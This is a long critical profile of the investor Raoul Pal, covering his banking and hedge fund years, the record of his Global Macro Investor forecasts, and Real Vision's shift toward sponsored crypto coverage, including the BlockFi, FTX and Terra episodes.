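# Raoul Pal's career: Goldman Sachs, Global Macro Investor and Real Vision

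## What did Raoul Pal do in finance before 2004?

Raoul Pal is a British investor and financial commentator. He worked in hedge fund sales at Goldman Sachs in London, then co-managed a fund at GLG Partners before leaving fund management in 2004, aged 36. He later founded Global Macro Investor, a high-priced research letter, and co-founded Real Vision, a financial video company. Since 2020 he has focused mainly on crypto and technology.

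A hedge fund is a private investment fund for wealthy or institutional clients. In *Hedge Funds and Financial Market Dynamics*, Jansen, Mathieson and colleagues (1998) attribute the character of hedge funds to their legal status, which leaves managers free to borrow, sell short and use derivatives. A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, and equity derivatives depend on shares or share indices. Global macro, the style Pal came to practise, means investing across currencies, bonds, shares and commodities based on a view of whole economies.

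For most of the 1990s Pal worked in hedge fund sales, the job at a bank of bringing hedge funds trade ideas and handling their orders. A salesperson sees what large clients buy and sell, sometimes before anybody else does, but does not run their money and may not know why they are trading.

### From charts to Goldman Sachs

Pal gives the fullest account of these years in CMC Markets' *Around the World in 80 trades with Raoul Pal*, a 2017 podcast interview. Most of the dates come from The Org's *Raoul Pal*, an online staff directory profile that cites no source for them.

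After earning a degree in economics and law at Plymouth, Pal joined Dow Jones Telerate in 1990, which supplied the price screens in bank dealing rooms. The Org lists him as a sales executive, while Pal describes his job as customer support for a product that did technical analysis, the forecasting of prices from patterns in past price charts. Part of the job was teaching traders to use the product. Pal knew nothing about technical analysis, so he learned it from a textbook by John Murphy and found that it suited the way he thought. Charts let him take in any market quickly and prompted him to ask why the price was moving. He still says that about 70% of certain chart patterns resolve in the direction of the trend, though he offers no data for the figure.

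In 1991 he moved to James Capel, a stockbroker owned by HSBC, where he worked in European equity derivatives and met his first hedge fund clients. He says that at NatWest, from 1995, he spoke every day to Paul Tudor Jones, one of the best-known macro traders, and dealt with Louis Bacon's Moore Capital, the Soros and Tiger funds, and Long-Term Capital Management, the fund that nearly failed in 1998. By his account, he was one of very few people in Europe covering all of them.

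Pal next worked at Goldman Sachs, though accounts of his role there differ. He told CMC Markets in an interview that the bank asked him to "start and manage" hedge fund sales in European shares and equity derivatives, and The Org lists him as head of the business. Real Vision, his own company, says that he "co-managed" it, and the biography that CMC Markets printed with the interview uses the same word. "Co-managed" is probably right, since a company has little reason to understate its chief executive's rank.

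The starting date is also uncertain. In *Raoul Pal*, Pal told Wolinsky's publication that he started the business in the mid-1990s. The Org lists him at Goldman from 1997 to 2001 and at NatWest until 1998, so at least one of its dates is wrong. Unlike a start in 1995, a start in 1997 or 1998 leaves room for the NatWest years. Pal's remark to McCormack (2019), in the August 2019 interview *Raoul Pal on Bitcoin as a Global Recession Hedge*, that "the majority of my career was at Goldman Sachs" is harder to reconcile with The Org's dates. They give him about four years there, out of fourteen before he left fund management and nearly thirty by the time he spoke.

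Pal says Goldman gave him a broader view of markets. His earlier clients had shown him how they traded shares. At Goldman he could also talk to people who dealt in bonds, currencies and commodities, and so work out how an investor such as George Soros or Stanley Druckenmiller built one idea out of several markets. The Felder Report says that Bacon, Tudor Jones and Tiger's Julian Robertson "essentially mentored" him. That overstates the relationship, since they were clients and he was their salesman, and the claim appears in the summary of an interview with Pal.

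The lesson Pal repeats most is from Tudor Jones, who told him that the best traders match the length of a trade to the length of the idea behind it. Tudor Jones said most people form a view about the coming year but trade it for a week or a month at a time. Pal himself concluded that an investor willing to wait between six months and five years would face less competition. Hedge funds report the value of their holdings every month, he reasons, so their managers try to avoid a bad month and end up trading over two or three weeks. He also thinks the business cycle, the alternation of expansion and recession, is easier to predict over the longer periods. He bases these claims on his experience and does not test them.

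### The South African trade

The trade Pal admired most was one he handled without understanding it. During the Asian crisis, in 1997 or 1998, the head of trading at one of his large clients told him to sell any South African shares, but not futures. Pal's desk spent days selling half a billion dollars' worth, or perhaps a billion (he is not sure), and several months later the client had him buy everything back. Pal estimated that the client had made 8 to 10% on the shares and asked whether it had been worth the trouble, but the client told him the gain was 58%.

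The shares were mostly a way to get rand. A fund that expects a currency to fall wants to borrow it, sell it for dollars, and buy it back for less when the loan is due. Foreigners who borrowed rand offshore were paying over 20% interest, by Pal's account. Borrowing shares cost about 0.5%. So the client borrowed shares, sold them in Johannesburg for rand, and bought dollars. After the rand fell, the client changed some of the dollars back into rand, bought the same shares and returned them.

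Suppose the fund sells borrowed shares for 500 million rand and converts the proceeds into $100 million at 5 rand to the dollar. Over six months, a rand loan of the same size at 20% would cost about $10 million in interest, while the fee for borrowing the shares is about $250,000. Pal called this an interest rate arbitrage, but it was riskier than that name suggests. The fund avoided the interest by betting against South African shares, and if those shares had risen far enough, the losses would have wiped out the saving. It also needed lenders who would accept other collateral so that it could convert the rand into dollars.

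Recorded exchange rates show a smaller fall in the rand in 1998 than the roughly 50% Pal describes. The Financial Stability Forum, an international body of financial authorities that studied the episode in 2000, found that the rand lost 25% between April and late August 1998, going from 5 to 6.7 per dollar. The fall is only slightly larger when measured from the end of 1997, when the rate was 4.87 (IMF, 1998). The rand did lose almost half its value in 2001, when it went from about 7.60 to 13.84 per dollar, according to the *Interim Report* (2002) of the Commission of Inquiry into the Rapid Depreciation of the Rand. Pal may have merged the two episodes.

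The 58% gain is easier to believe than the 50% fall. In the example above, with the rand at 6.7 and shares down by Pal's estimate of about 9%, buying back costs about $68 million and the fund makes 32%. But the Financial Stability Forum also found that the Johannesburg index fell by 40% over those months. With that fall, buying back costs about $45 million and the profit is 55%, before interest earned on the dollars. A fund that caught nearly the whole move could therefore have made close to what the client claimed. However, it would have made more on the shares than on the currency, and in Pal's account the shares were "just a bonus on the side". Borrowing could also have raised the return, and Pal does not say what sum the 58% was earned on.

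His description of the rules is only partly right. Pal speaks of "two currencies" in South Africa, one of them closed to foreigners. The country had a dual exchange rate for decades, but the commission dates its abolition to 10 March 1995, well before the trade. Limits on borrowing by foreigners inside the country remained. The commission's *Final Report* quotes a 2001 central bank statement that the existing rules excluded the financing of short rand positions in domestic markets. If banks observed the same rules in 1998, borrowing shares would have been a way around them, because a share loan is not a rand loan. South African tax law recognised the practice. SARS's *Income Tax Practice Note 5 of 1999* (1999) defines a lending arrangement as one that lets the borrower deliver shares it has sold, and the note covers non-residents.

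Pal also says that speculation did not affect onshore interest rates. That can be true only of the early part of the crisis, because the rate at which the South African Reserve Bank lent to banks rose from 14.8% in mid-May 1998 to 24% on 22 June. The Financial Stability Forum judged that exchange controls did not appear to have constrained foreigners from betting against the rand, and it reported market estimates of $8–9 billion in short positions. Pal's client had found a cheaper way to enter a crowded trade, and by his figures its position was equal to about a tenth of that total.

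These points don't disprove the story. Pal learned of the currency side from a phone call afterwards and retold it some twenty years later, without naming the client or the bank he was working for. He says that when the first bids for British 3G mobile phone licences came in far above expectations, the same client quickly inferred that every other European government would hold a sale too, and that the established phone companies would nearly bankrupt themselves bidding. Pal calls these "knock on effects", and he came to regard spotting them as the core of global macro.

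### GLG Partners and the options loss

In 2001 Pal moved into managing money at GLG Partners, a London hedge fund firm. He told McCormack that he "started and managed" a hedge fund there. Real Vision says he co-managed the GLG Global Macro Fund, and Pal mentions a co-manager when he talks about its losses. CMC Markets calls the fund successful but gives no figures. No independent figures for its size or returns appear to be public, so outsiders can't judge his record as a fund manager.

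The only trade Pal describes in any detail lost money. In 2002 or 2003, as he remembers it, the US Federal Reserve had finished cutting interest rates and was holding them steady. Pal and his co-manager used a combination of options to make what he calls "an absolutely enormous bet" that the Fed would keep rates unchanged, and some of Europe's largest macro funds did the same. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, called the strike. Options cost more when traders expect larger price swings, or higher volatility, so a bet that prices will stay calm usually involves selling some options. Pal believed he had limited the possible loss to a very small amount.

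He does not name the structure, but a butterfly would fit. In a butterfly, a fund buys one option at a low strike and one at a high strike, and sells two at a strike halfway between. If it pays 10 for the pair it buys and receives 9 for the pair it sells, it loses 1 when the market has moved a long way by expiry, because the four contracts cancel out. It makes several times that amount if the market has stayed near the middle strike.

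Before expiry, though, the position is worth whatever dealers will quote for it. Suppose they raise the price of the pair the fund has sold from 9 to 14, but the price of the pair it owns only from 10 to 11. Closing the position now costs 3, on top of the 1 already spent. The fund has lost 4, which is four times the most it could have lost by holding to expiry and the same multiple that Pal gives.

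A general rise in volatility would not cause this. If dealers price all the options consistently, a butterfly cannot be worth less than zero, because anyone could then collect money for taking it on with no risk of loss. The dealers must have marked up the options the funds had sold by far more than the options the funds owned. Pal's interviewer suggested this, describing an "S shaped skew" instead of a normal one (the skew is the pattern of volatilities quoted across different strikes). Pal agreed, and said that the dealers knew the funds' positions and what would hurt them. A less sinister possibility is that the options expired on different dates, in which case the cap on the loss was never as firm as he thought.

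In principle the funds could have waited for expiry, but a fund has to value its holdings at current prices, and Pal says they were all forced out at a loss on what "should have been a winning trade". He does not give the strikes and dates needed to check whether it would have won, and his account is the only source for the episode. He blames himself, saying that the position was too large and that its complexity hid a risk he had not known he was taking.

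### Why he left at 36

Pal says he left because hedge funds' clients had changed. The rich families who backed Soros early on would accept losing 30% in one year for the chance of making 100% in another. The pension funds now arriving wanted returns of 8 or 10% with very little movement from month to month. He said in Business Insider's *A hedge fund manager who retired at 36 says you should stay away...* that they "wanted it to look like a bond". In his view, this suited a few very large firms and pushed everyone else into the same short-term trades that he had concluded were the wrong place to compete.

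Figures from the time support part of this. The Financial Stability Forum cited an estimate in *The FSF Recommendations and Concerns Raised by Highly Leveraged Institutions (HLIs)* (2002) that institutions such as pension funds and insurers supplied about 25% of hedge fund capital in 2000, up from 5% in 1993. It also reported that the very large macro funds of the 1990s had shrunk or closed. But wealthy individuals still provided most of the money, and global macro funds were among the best performers of 2001, the year Pal joined GLG.

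He goes further in the CMC Markets interview, saying he realised that the hedge fund business "was going to die". But the industry was growing quickly. The Forum conservatively estimated its capital at $400–500 billion in late 2001, up from $175–300 billion at the end of 1998. The kind of fund that Pal had admired from the sales desk, with large bets and large swings, was fading, however. He moved to the Mediterranean coast of Spain and, according to Real Vision, began publishing Global Macro Investor in January 2005.

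## What is Global Macro Investor, and how did its forecasts turn out?

Pal started Global Macro Investor (GMI) in the Spanish coastal town of Jávea and writes it for professional investors. The book publisher Pan Macmillan says he founded the business in 2004, and Real Vision dates the first issue to January 2005, so he may have set up the business some months before he began publishing.

Pal told McCormack that the letter's readers are large hedge funds, family offices (firms that invest for a rich family), sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and governments. Business Insider's 2014 article *A Former Hedge Fund Star Just Launched His Own Channel* reported that a subscription cost tens of thousands of dollars and that only a handful of people had access. The hedge fund manager Kyle Bass had once mentioned the letter to his own investors. In August 2017 the host of the MacroVoices podcast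 interview *When will the dollar route end?* put the price at $40,000 a year. Fifty subscribers at that price would bring in $2 million a year, so Pal did not need a wide readership.

He still writes the letter, and Real Vision offers its Pro Macro members deeper analysis from his research. For a time he also emailed free excerpts. *Short Excerpts from Global Macro Investor*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, lists 88, the last from about 2024.

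The letter's small circulation makes its record hard to check. To judge a trade recommendation, an outsider needs its date, the price at the time, the size Pal suggested and the point at which he told readers to get out. Those details are in back issues held by paying clients, who have little reason to publish them. *U.S. stocks may slide 24% as recession looms* (Bruno, 2011), a Bloomberg report, quoted the July 2011 issue at some length, although Business Insider wrote that the letter never leaks. But the public mostly sees the forecasts that Pal repeats in interviews and the ones alarming enough to make news. Real Vision's biography of him says that GMI has "one of the best proven track records" in the industry, but gives no returns or list of trades to support the claim.

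### How Pal forecasts

Pal starts from the ISM index, a monthly survey of US manufacturers in which a reading above 50 signals growth. In a May 2016 interview with The Investor's Podcast, he said that most schools of economics had failed and that he didn't try to work out what drives the business cycle. It is enough for him that the economy keeps moving between peak and trough and that the index follows economic output closely. Using readings going back to 1947, he counts the months between past peaks and troughs to estimate when the next turn is due. He also counts how often a fall to a given level led to a recession.

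He gave the resulting scale in The Investor's Podcast's *Macro Investing & New Opportunities* (2017), recorded that March. He saw some risk of recession at 50, and put the probability at about 80% at 47 and 100% at 46. These figures are more exact than the historical record can justify, because the United States had only eleven recessions between 1947 and 2017. The index had also given a recent false alarm around the end of 2015, when it fell to about 48 and no recession followed.

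Pal says that a chart of the ISM index and a chart of the yearly change in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, are "basically the same chart". He concludes that shares do not fall for long unless the ISM index drops below 50. He says bond yields and commodity prices follow the cycle too, though central banks' bond purchases have distorted yields. The ISM index is hard to trade on because, if it moves together with shares, the latest reading mostly confirms what shares have already done. Pal accepts that the index leads only sometimes, so he also has to forecast it, which he does by counting months and using other economic data.

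Pal uses price charts as a check, looking at whether a market is trending and whether it has reached a level where it turned before. He says he is "blind without a chart". In 2017 he told CMC Markets that he was staying out of many trades because prices were moving against his view and the economic data hadn't yet confirmed it.

Finally, he compares the possible gain with the possible loss. In March 2017 he thought US shares might rise another 10% or, in a bear market, fall 40%, so he did not want to own them. But he would not bet against them until the economy weakened. He usually holds a position for six months to five years, which gives a forecast time to prove correct but also makes it hard to tell a wrong forecast from an early one.

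### The 2008 call and the 2009 mistake

Pal's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from the financial crisis. Pan Macmillan counts him among a fairly small number of investors who predicted the mortgage crisis, and he says 2007 and 2008 were "spectacularly good years" for him.

Bruno supplies the best evidence from outside Pal's own companies. He reports that in December 2007 Pal predicted that the main US interest rate would fall to near zero and that the Federal Reserve's action would not stop shares from falling. The rate was above 4% at the time, and the Fed cut it to almost zero a year later. In June 2008 Pal wrote that the recession would be "deeper and longer than people are forecasting" and that the S&P 500 could fall as low as 800. The index stood at 1,385.67 that day, so a fall to 800 would have meant a drop of 42%. By March 2009 it had fallen 51%, to 676.53.

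These were good forecasts, and the one about interest rates was bold. But the evidence for them dates from three years later, and no press report from 2007 or 2008 seems to mention them. Bruno quotes the June report and gives the index level on its date, which suggests that he saw a copy, perhaps from Pal. Neither forecast, as he reports it, mentions mortgages.

Pal's first forecast, in December 2007, was not especially early either. US shares had peaked in October, and the recession began in December. Others were giving similar warnings. A columnist at Fortune (2025) recalls arguing in late 2007 that American consumers were near their limit, and quoting the economist Nouriel Roubini, who agreed.

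It is also unclear how much the ISM index helped him. The index was at 51.1 early in 2008, which does not count as a warning on the scale Pal gave in 2017, but the recession had already started by then. The index fell to 33.3 by the end of the year. Either he was relying on something else or he correctly judged where the index would go next.

In 2009 the index turned up, but Pal didn't believe it. He told CMC Markets that he was so caught up in the crisis and so worried about the worst outcomes that he "ignored my entire framework and went with my gut". The S&P 500 gained about 65% between its March low and the end of the year. For most of that time Pal bet on another fall, closing his positions and then trying again. He says he lost a lot of money, but doesn't say how much or whether subscribers who followed him also lost money.

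Pal presents 2009 as a lesson in sticking to the framework, but he made a similar mistake the next year. In May 2010 he predicted a repeat of the 1929–1933 crash and wrote that he was "so nervous I can't sleep at night". The ISM index was then close to 60, a strong reading. The S&P 500 rose 23% over the following twelve months, by Bruno's figures.

His July 2011 forecasts were more accurate. With the S&P 500 at about 1,309, he told Bruno that it might fall to 1,000 by the end of the year and that the decline would probably speed up in late summer. Shares dropped sharply in August, and the index closed as low as 1,099 in October before recovering to 1,258 by year-end. He also thought a US recession was the most likely outcome, but it did not happen.

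He was more accurate about the euro, which stood at $1.41. He expected it to fall to $1.20, bounce, and then "finally roll over and head well below parity" with the dollar. It dropped to about $1.21 a year later, rebounded to almost $1.40 in 2014, and fell to about $1.04 by the start of 2017. It went below parity only in 2022, and then only slightly. This is probably the most impressive forecast in the public record after those of 2007 and 2008, because he predicted the path as well as the direction.

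### "The End Game"

The July 2011 issue also outlined Pal's most famous failed forecast. He compared Greece to Bear Stearns and Spain to Lehman Brothers, two American investment banks that collapsed in 2008, and expected "multiple sovereign defaults" once Spain failed. In May 2012 he developed the idea into a presentation called "The End Game", which he gave in Shanghai. The financial blog Zero Hedge published extracts, which spread quickly. *The End Game*, a repost on the trading blog Slope of Hope, preserves much of the wording.

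Pal argued that the collapse would start with the failure of a major European bank. Governments already had too much debt to rescue it, so the rest of the European banking system would fail too. The governments would then go bankrupt, partly because they relied on those banks for loans, as Catholic Online's *Mainstream economist predicts sovereign collapse within 18 months* (2012) explained. Britain would follow, then Japan and China, and then the United States. Pal saw "almost no brakes in the system" to stop this.

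Pal thought derivatives made the problem worse. He wrote that $70 trillion of government debt in the large rich economies was the collateral for $700 trillion of derivatives, equal to 1,200% of world output. If the bonds failed, he argued, everything that depended on them would fail too, ending fiat money (currency not backed by a commodity) and fractional reserve banking, in which banks lend out most of their deposits.

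In the meantime he expected bond yields to stick at 1% in the United States, Germany, Britain and Japan. He also expected governments to ban short selling, put options (which gain value when prices fall) and credit default swaps (which pay out if a borrower defaults), leaving only the dollar and gold to trade.

Pal said investors had "around 6 months left of trading in Western markets" to protect themselves, and that 2012 and 2013 would "usher in the end". Catholic Online reported that he expected the first big bank to collapse within 18 months. Financial Survival Network (2012), a podcast, repeated the six-month deadline and told listeners that gold and silver would help them through. Michael West Media's *Are the wolves about to get it right?* (2012) called the presentation conjecture, though it noted that Spain's banking crisis had since got worse, as Pal had predicted.

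The $700 trillion figure greatly overstates the money at risk because it is a notional amount, the sum on which the parties to a contract calculate their payments. If two banks exchange a fixed interest rate for a variable one on $100 million, and the rates differ by one percentage point, one bank pays the other $1 million a year. Neither owes the other the $100 million. The collateral covers what a party might lose if the other side failed, which is usually a small fraction of the notional amount. Pal's percentage was also wrong, since it implies world output of about $58 trillion, when the actual figure for 2011 was over $70 trillion. Derivatives can still bring down a bank or an insurer, but comparing their notional value with government debt is a poor way to judge how likely that is.

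The chain itself was more plausible. Weak banks and weak governments in southern Europe were dragging each other down, and Spain asked for European help with its banks in June 2012. But Pal underrated the European Central Bank. In July its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the bank then announced a plan to buy the bonds of governments in trouble. A central bank can create the currency those governments owe, so it could break the link between a failing bank and a bankrupt state, and the promise alone brought borrowing costs down.

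By the end of 2013, all of Pal's deadlines had passed. Western markets were open, no chain of bank failures and government defaults had spread across the world, and the S&P 500 was about 45% higher than at the start of June 2012. Gold, one of the two assets he expected to survive, had lost about a quarter of its value. Some smaller predictions came partly true. Government bond yields were very low in the summer of 2012, and Spain and Italy temporarily restricted short selling, but neither led to the collapse he had predicted.

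When Business Insider raised the failure in 2014, Pal replied that the debt dynamics were still there and "nothing has been resolved". His own company was franker. The description of Real Vision's *The End Game* (2014), a video in which his co-founder Grant Williams questions him, concedes that many of the "apocalyptic predictions failed to materialize" and asks whether he was "wrong or just early". (It also calls the presentation the most widely read financial article in internet history, without giving any figures.)

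Pal was wrong, because the collapse he had forecast within about eighteen months did not happen, even though governments had not paid down their debts. He had urged people to act within six months, but an investor who sold everything in June 2012 missed a large rise in shares, and a later crisis would not have made up for that. Without the dates, he was predicting only that heavy debts may one day cause a crisis, which few people would dispute.

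### The dollar, and a recession that came late

Pal's bet on the dollar went better. In 2017 he told CMC Markets that he had held it for "four years or so", or since about 2013. A few months later he told MacroVoices that his entry price was about $1.485 per euro, a level the euro had last reached in May 2011. He may have been adding to an older position in 2013. At the August 2017 rate of about $1.19, he was up roughly 20% if he started at $1.485 and about 10% if he started at a typical 2013 price.

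Pal reasoned that companies and governments around the world had borrowed trillions of dollars while earning in other currencies. When the dollar rises, those debts become harder to repay and borrowers rush to buy dollars, pushing the currency up further. A stronger dollar also tends to depress emerging markets and commodities, which trade in dollars. By May 2016, the dollar had risen 37% from its low. The two earlier dollar bull markets had reached 50% and 100%, so Pal thought it had a long way to go. He later acknowledged that two cases were a very small sample.

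By August 2017 Pal was still a dollar bull, but "a nervous one". The dollar index, which measures the currency against six others, had fallen 9.5% from its high, and he had noticed that no earlier dollar bull market had continued after a fall of more than 10%. He still expected the index to gain another 15 or 20%. By early 2018 it had dropped from about 92 at the time of MacroVoices (2017) to about 89, more than 10% below its high. It later recovered, but by the end of 2019 it had not made the gains he expected.

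While holding dollars, Pal kept warning about shares. In an October 2016 interview with Business Insider, *There's 'something bad on the horizon'*, he advised ordinary investors to get out of the markets. "There's no point in playing right now," he said, adding that the drumbeat was the same as in 2000 and 2007. The S&P 500 was then at about 2,150. It dipped briefly before the presidential election, then rose to 3,386 by February 2020, a gain of more than 50% before dividends. Its lowest close in the pandemic crash, in March 2020, was 2,237, so someone who took his advice and waited for the crash would still have bought back at a higher price.

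Pal's own rule did not support the warning, because the ISM index had climbed back above 50 and stood at 57.7 in March 2017. He said then that he would not bet against shares yet, but that the US expansion, already in its eighth year, had "another year or two" as an "absolute maximum", because the two longest expansions on record had lasted about nine and ten years. That is a weak basis for a limit, since records can be broken, and Pal himself pointed out to McCormack in 2019 that Australia was still in the longest expansion in its history. He also argued that since 1910 a recession had followed within 12 to 15 months of every change of government after a two-term president. By that rule, one should have begun by the spring of 2018.

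The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, put the end of the expansion in February 2020. That was almost three years after Pal spoke, and nearly a year later than his forecast allowed. The immediate cause was the pandemic, which his model of the cycle could not have predicted. In the Real Vision presentation *Is Recession Coming?* (July 2019), he had warned of a rising risk of global recession and of a "doom loop" that could make it catastrophic. The ISM index fell below 50 the following month and stayed there for the rest of the year, so the warning was reasonable by his method. Nobody can know whether a recession would have come without the virus.

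His other forecasts from 2017 had mixed results. In March he said US inflation, then 2.7%, should fall to about 1.5% within six months, and by June it was 1.6%. He recommended Indian shares for the next five or ten years because of the country's new digital identity and payment systems. The main Indian index rose almost 90% in rupees over the next five years. But he also called Iran the best investment idea in the world for anyone who could wait ten years, because he expected the country to open up to Americans soon. The United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, and the rial lost most of its value.

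Pal's bond forecasts are the hardest to judge. In March 2017 he predicted that yields would halve within 18 months. The ten-year US government yield instead rose from 2.5% to about 3%, which lowered bond prices. In August 2017 he told MacroVoices that this yield would drop to 0.5% at the bottom of the cycle, probably within 18 months to two years. That level seemed absurd to many people. The yield climbed above 3.2% in late 2018, then fell to about 0.5% in March 2020, seven months later than he had predicted. An investor who bought bonds without borrowing and held them made good money, but one who had borrowed heavily might have had to sell in 2018.

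Pal could fairly argue that counting hits and misses is the wrong test, because he looks for trades that gain several times what they risk, and one like 2008 might cover the losses from several false alarms. That may have happened, but confirming it would require the sizes and closing dates of his trades, which are in the letter. The misses matter more for people who heard only his public warnings. Between 2009 and 2017 he repeatedly expected recessions or crashes too soon, often while the ISM index pointed to growth. In 2016 he acknowledged that he had misjudged the size of downturns before. His forecasts from 2009 to 2012 fit well with what Elfenbein (2010) suggested in *Everybody Predicted the Financial Crisis*, that an investor who gets one crisis right may be worse placed to see the next turn, "because your biases have been confirmed".

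## How did Real Vision begin, and how did it change?

Pal says he started Real Vision because people outside finance had no warning of the 2008 crisis. He had predicted it for clients of Global Macro Investor, and friends of his parents later asked him why nobody had told them. He told McCormack that he understood why the banks kept quiet, since they had shareholders and were close to failing, but that "the media did a terrible job". He gave Good Money Guide, a British website that compares brokers, a similar account of the euro crisis of 2012, which he watched from Spain.

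In 2007 or 2008, a friend who was running the British broadcaster ITV told Pal about the threat from YouTube. The friend said ITV paid £100 million for its broadcasting licence, while nobody needed a licence to put video online. ITV planned to wait. Pal concluded that a newcomer could build a "Netflix of finance" before the established companies reacted.

Real Vision (2020) traces the company to "wine-soaked conversations" in the Spanish village of Jesus Pobre, where Pal met Damian Horner, a British advertising executive. The other founders were Grant Williams, who wrote the investment newsletter *Things That Make You Go Hmmm*, and Remi Tétot, a colleague of Pal's. They launched the service in September 2014.

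The founders assumed that people who had foreseen one crisis would be worth listening to about the next. Pal's "End Game" forecast failed, which gave some reason to doubt that assumption.

### Long interviews at $400 a year

Pal described the new service to Business Insider as "somewhere between TED and Netflix and The Economist". He and his colleagues interviewed investors for an hour at a time, whereas financial television might give them three minutes. Many of the guests avoided publicity but knew Pal from his years in hedge fund sales or from reading his letter. They included Stanley Druckenmiller, the fund manager Anthony Deden and the short-seller Marc Cohodes.

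A Real Vision subscription cost $400 a year, discounted to $200 at launch. Even at full price, the company needed a hundred subscribers to earn what one reader of Global Macro Investor was paying in 2017, so it had to find a large audience. Pal told CMC Markets that he and his friends had started a media business "stupidly, knowing nothing about media".

In the same 2017 interview he said Real Vision had "no advertising, no sponsorship". It already sold written research, and it used a free newsletter and a podcast to attract new customers. Because it relied on subscribers, no advertiser could ask for kinder coverage. But an hour of friendly conversation could still be worth a lot to a guest, since fund managers often own the investments they recommend.

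In a Good Money Guide interview, probably from 2019, Pal said Real Vision had about 45,000 subscribers and another 250,000 people following its free channels. The company had two written research businesses, ran live events and sold a membership at $25,000 a year. At $400 each, 45,000 subscribers would have paid $18 million a year, but Real Vision also sold subscriptions at a discount, and it does not publish its revenue. Pal said fast growth had led to periods of negative cash flow, and that customers had provided all the capital the business needed.

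### Grant Williams leaves

On 22 March 2020 Real Vision posted *Grant Williams, Thank You* (2020), a 16-minute compilation of Williams's interviews, and wished him well in "the next chapter in his life". Protos' *How Raoul Pal’s Real Vision left its audience in the dark*, a critical article from a crypto news site, dates his departure to 2019. Both may be partly right, because subscribers commenting on the video had noticed his absence for months, one of them for almost nine.

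Neither Williams nor Pal seems to have given a reason in public. Subscribers guessed at reasons, such as a falling-out over the company's direction. Their comments are better evidence of how they thought Real Vision had changed. Several remembered about three videos a week, all worth watching, and complained that they now had to pick through daily updates and trading ideas. Others disliked the new price tiers, which kept some material from ordinary members. One wrote that Real Vision had "re-instituted the insider/outsider access to information" that it was founded to end.

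These were mostly admirers of Williams, so they don't represent all subscribers. A few defended the new programmes. But the complaint about tiers is hard to dismiss, because Pal had told Business Insider in 2014 that "the idea is not to be an exclusive service".

### The crypto channel and its sponsors

In November 2020 Real Vision opened a crypto channel and made it free for the first twelve months. The company's announcement, *Pioneering Financial Media Outlet Launches Breakthrough Crypto Vertical* (2020), said that the sponsors, Silvergate and BlockFi, were "providing funding and essential content". Silvergate was a California bank that served crypto businesses, and BlockFi took crypto deposits and lent them out. In the same announcement Ash Bennington, the channel's editor, said that the subscription model spared Real Vision the advertising that "clogs other outlets".

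The arrangement was disclosed, but it was a large change from 2017. Two companies that stood to gain from enthusiasm for crypto were now funding a channel that taught the public about crypto and supplying some of its material. The announcement included BlockFi's claim of a "0% loss rate" on more than $2 billion in assets.

Real Vision's business was good for a while. CoinDesk's *Real Vision Raises $35M in Bid to Shake Up Financial Media* (June 2021) reported that the company had secured $25 million from investors and was finalising another $10 million. All the investors were subscribers. Real Vision had over 100 employees and more than 100,000 members, and Pal planned to spend the money on acquisitions, product development and online education.

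Both sponsors, BlockFi and Silvergate, later failed. BlockFi had lent money to the sister company of the crypto exchange FTX and relied on FTX for credit. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, the same month FTX collapsed. Silvergate's crypto customers withdrew about two thirds of their deposits in the last quarter of that year. The bank announced in March 2023 that it would close and later repaid its depositors, and its parent company filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Few people foresaw this in 2020, when Silvergate was a profitable, regulated bank. BlockFi was the riskier partner because customers who lent it crypto had no deposit insurance.

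### From interviews to promotion?

Protos argues that Real Vision's crypto coverage began as a real debate about alternatives to gold and turned into "one big promotional exercise". Investors such as Mike Novogratz and Dan Morehead appeared increasingly often and talked up assets they owned. The site acknowledges that sceptics, most often the fund manager Mike Green, sometimes got to make their case. It also criticises Pal for disclosing his own holdings only sporadically.

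Pal responded, according to Protos, that nobody had ever paid him to give a crypto product or token access to his platform. Protos produces no evidence of such a payment. But the denial does not fully answer the criticism, because Pal owned crypto himself and would gain if viewers bought it. The BlockFi deal also casts some doubt on the denial, because BlockFi paid Real Vision and appeared on the platform, although it sold accounts and loans rather than a token.

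A remark Pal made before the channel existed also supports the critics. When McCormack asked him in 2019 how to get ordinary people interested in Bitcoin, Pal replied that "greed is the easiest" way. He suggested they put in a modest 5 or 10% of their savings, and thought they would learn about the risks after making and losing some money, which is nearly the opposite of warning them in advance.

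Cohodes, once one of Real Vision's most admired guests, accused Pal of going easy on many people in crypto and deliberately leaving out the industry's bad side. He also implied that Pal had kept him from debating Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, because the result would have been negative. Both accusations come from Protos's summary, which includes no reply from Pal about the debate.

Cohodes had publicly called FTX a scam months before it failed, according to *Who is Sam Bankman-Fried and What Really Happened at FTX?*, a Hidden Forces podcast. But Blockworks, a crypto media company, reported in March 2023 that he had bet against the shares of Silvergate, Real Vision's sponsor, so he stood to profit from its fall.

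Pal interviewed Bankman-Fried himself in the summer of 2022, after several crypto lenders had run into trouble. In *The Crypto Mess and The Future*, a summary of the conversation by Real Vision employee Jurkschat, the two men agree on almost everything. Bankman-Fried blamed the lenders' failures on a lack of transparency and said outsiders had "no way to know what was going to happen until it was too late". Jurkschat reports no question about FTX's own books. Within months it emerged that FTX had secretly used its customers' money, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. He fooled many other interviewers too, and the full conversation may have been tougher than the summary. But Cohodes was already making his accusations, and Pal had time to raise them in an hour-long interview.

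### What Pal said about Terra and Luna

Terra was a crypto project with two linked tokens, UST and Luna. UST was a stablecoin, meant to hold a steady price of one dollar, and anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna. Redeeming a billion UST would create 12.5 million Luna if Luna traded at $80, but a billion if it traded at $1. That many new tokens would push Luna's price down further and frighten more holders into leaving.

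A run of this kind destroyed Terra in three days in May 2022 and wiped out $50 billion. Liu, Makarov and Schoar found in *Anatomy of a Run* that the run centred on Anchor, a lending programme that promised high yields to people who deposited UST.

Protos writes that Pal called Terra-Luna "risk-free" in November 2022, shortly before the project collapsed. That date cannot be right, because the collapse came six months earlier. November 2021 would fit, but Protos does not say where Pal made the remark, and no original source seems to have surfaced. Without one, the remark should not count against him.

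Hedgeye's *Crypto Bloodbath* (2022) contains a better-documented comment, quoting Pal congratulating his team in December 2021 for "nailing Luna... really great call". Luna had risen from under a dollar to more than $50 in the previous year, so he was praising gains already made. Anyone who kept holding lost nearly everything, including early buyers who could have sold at a large profit.

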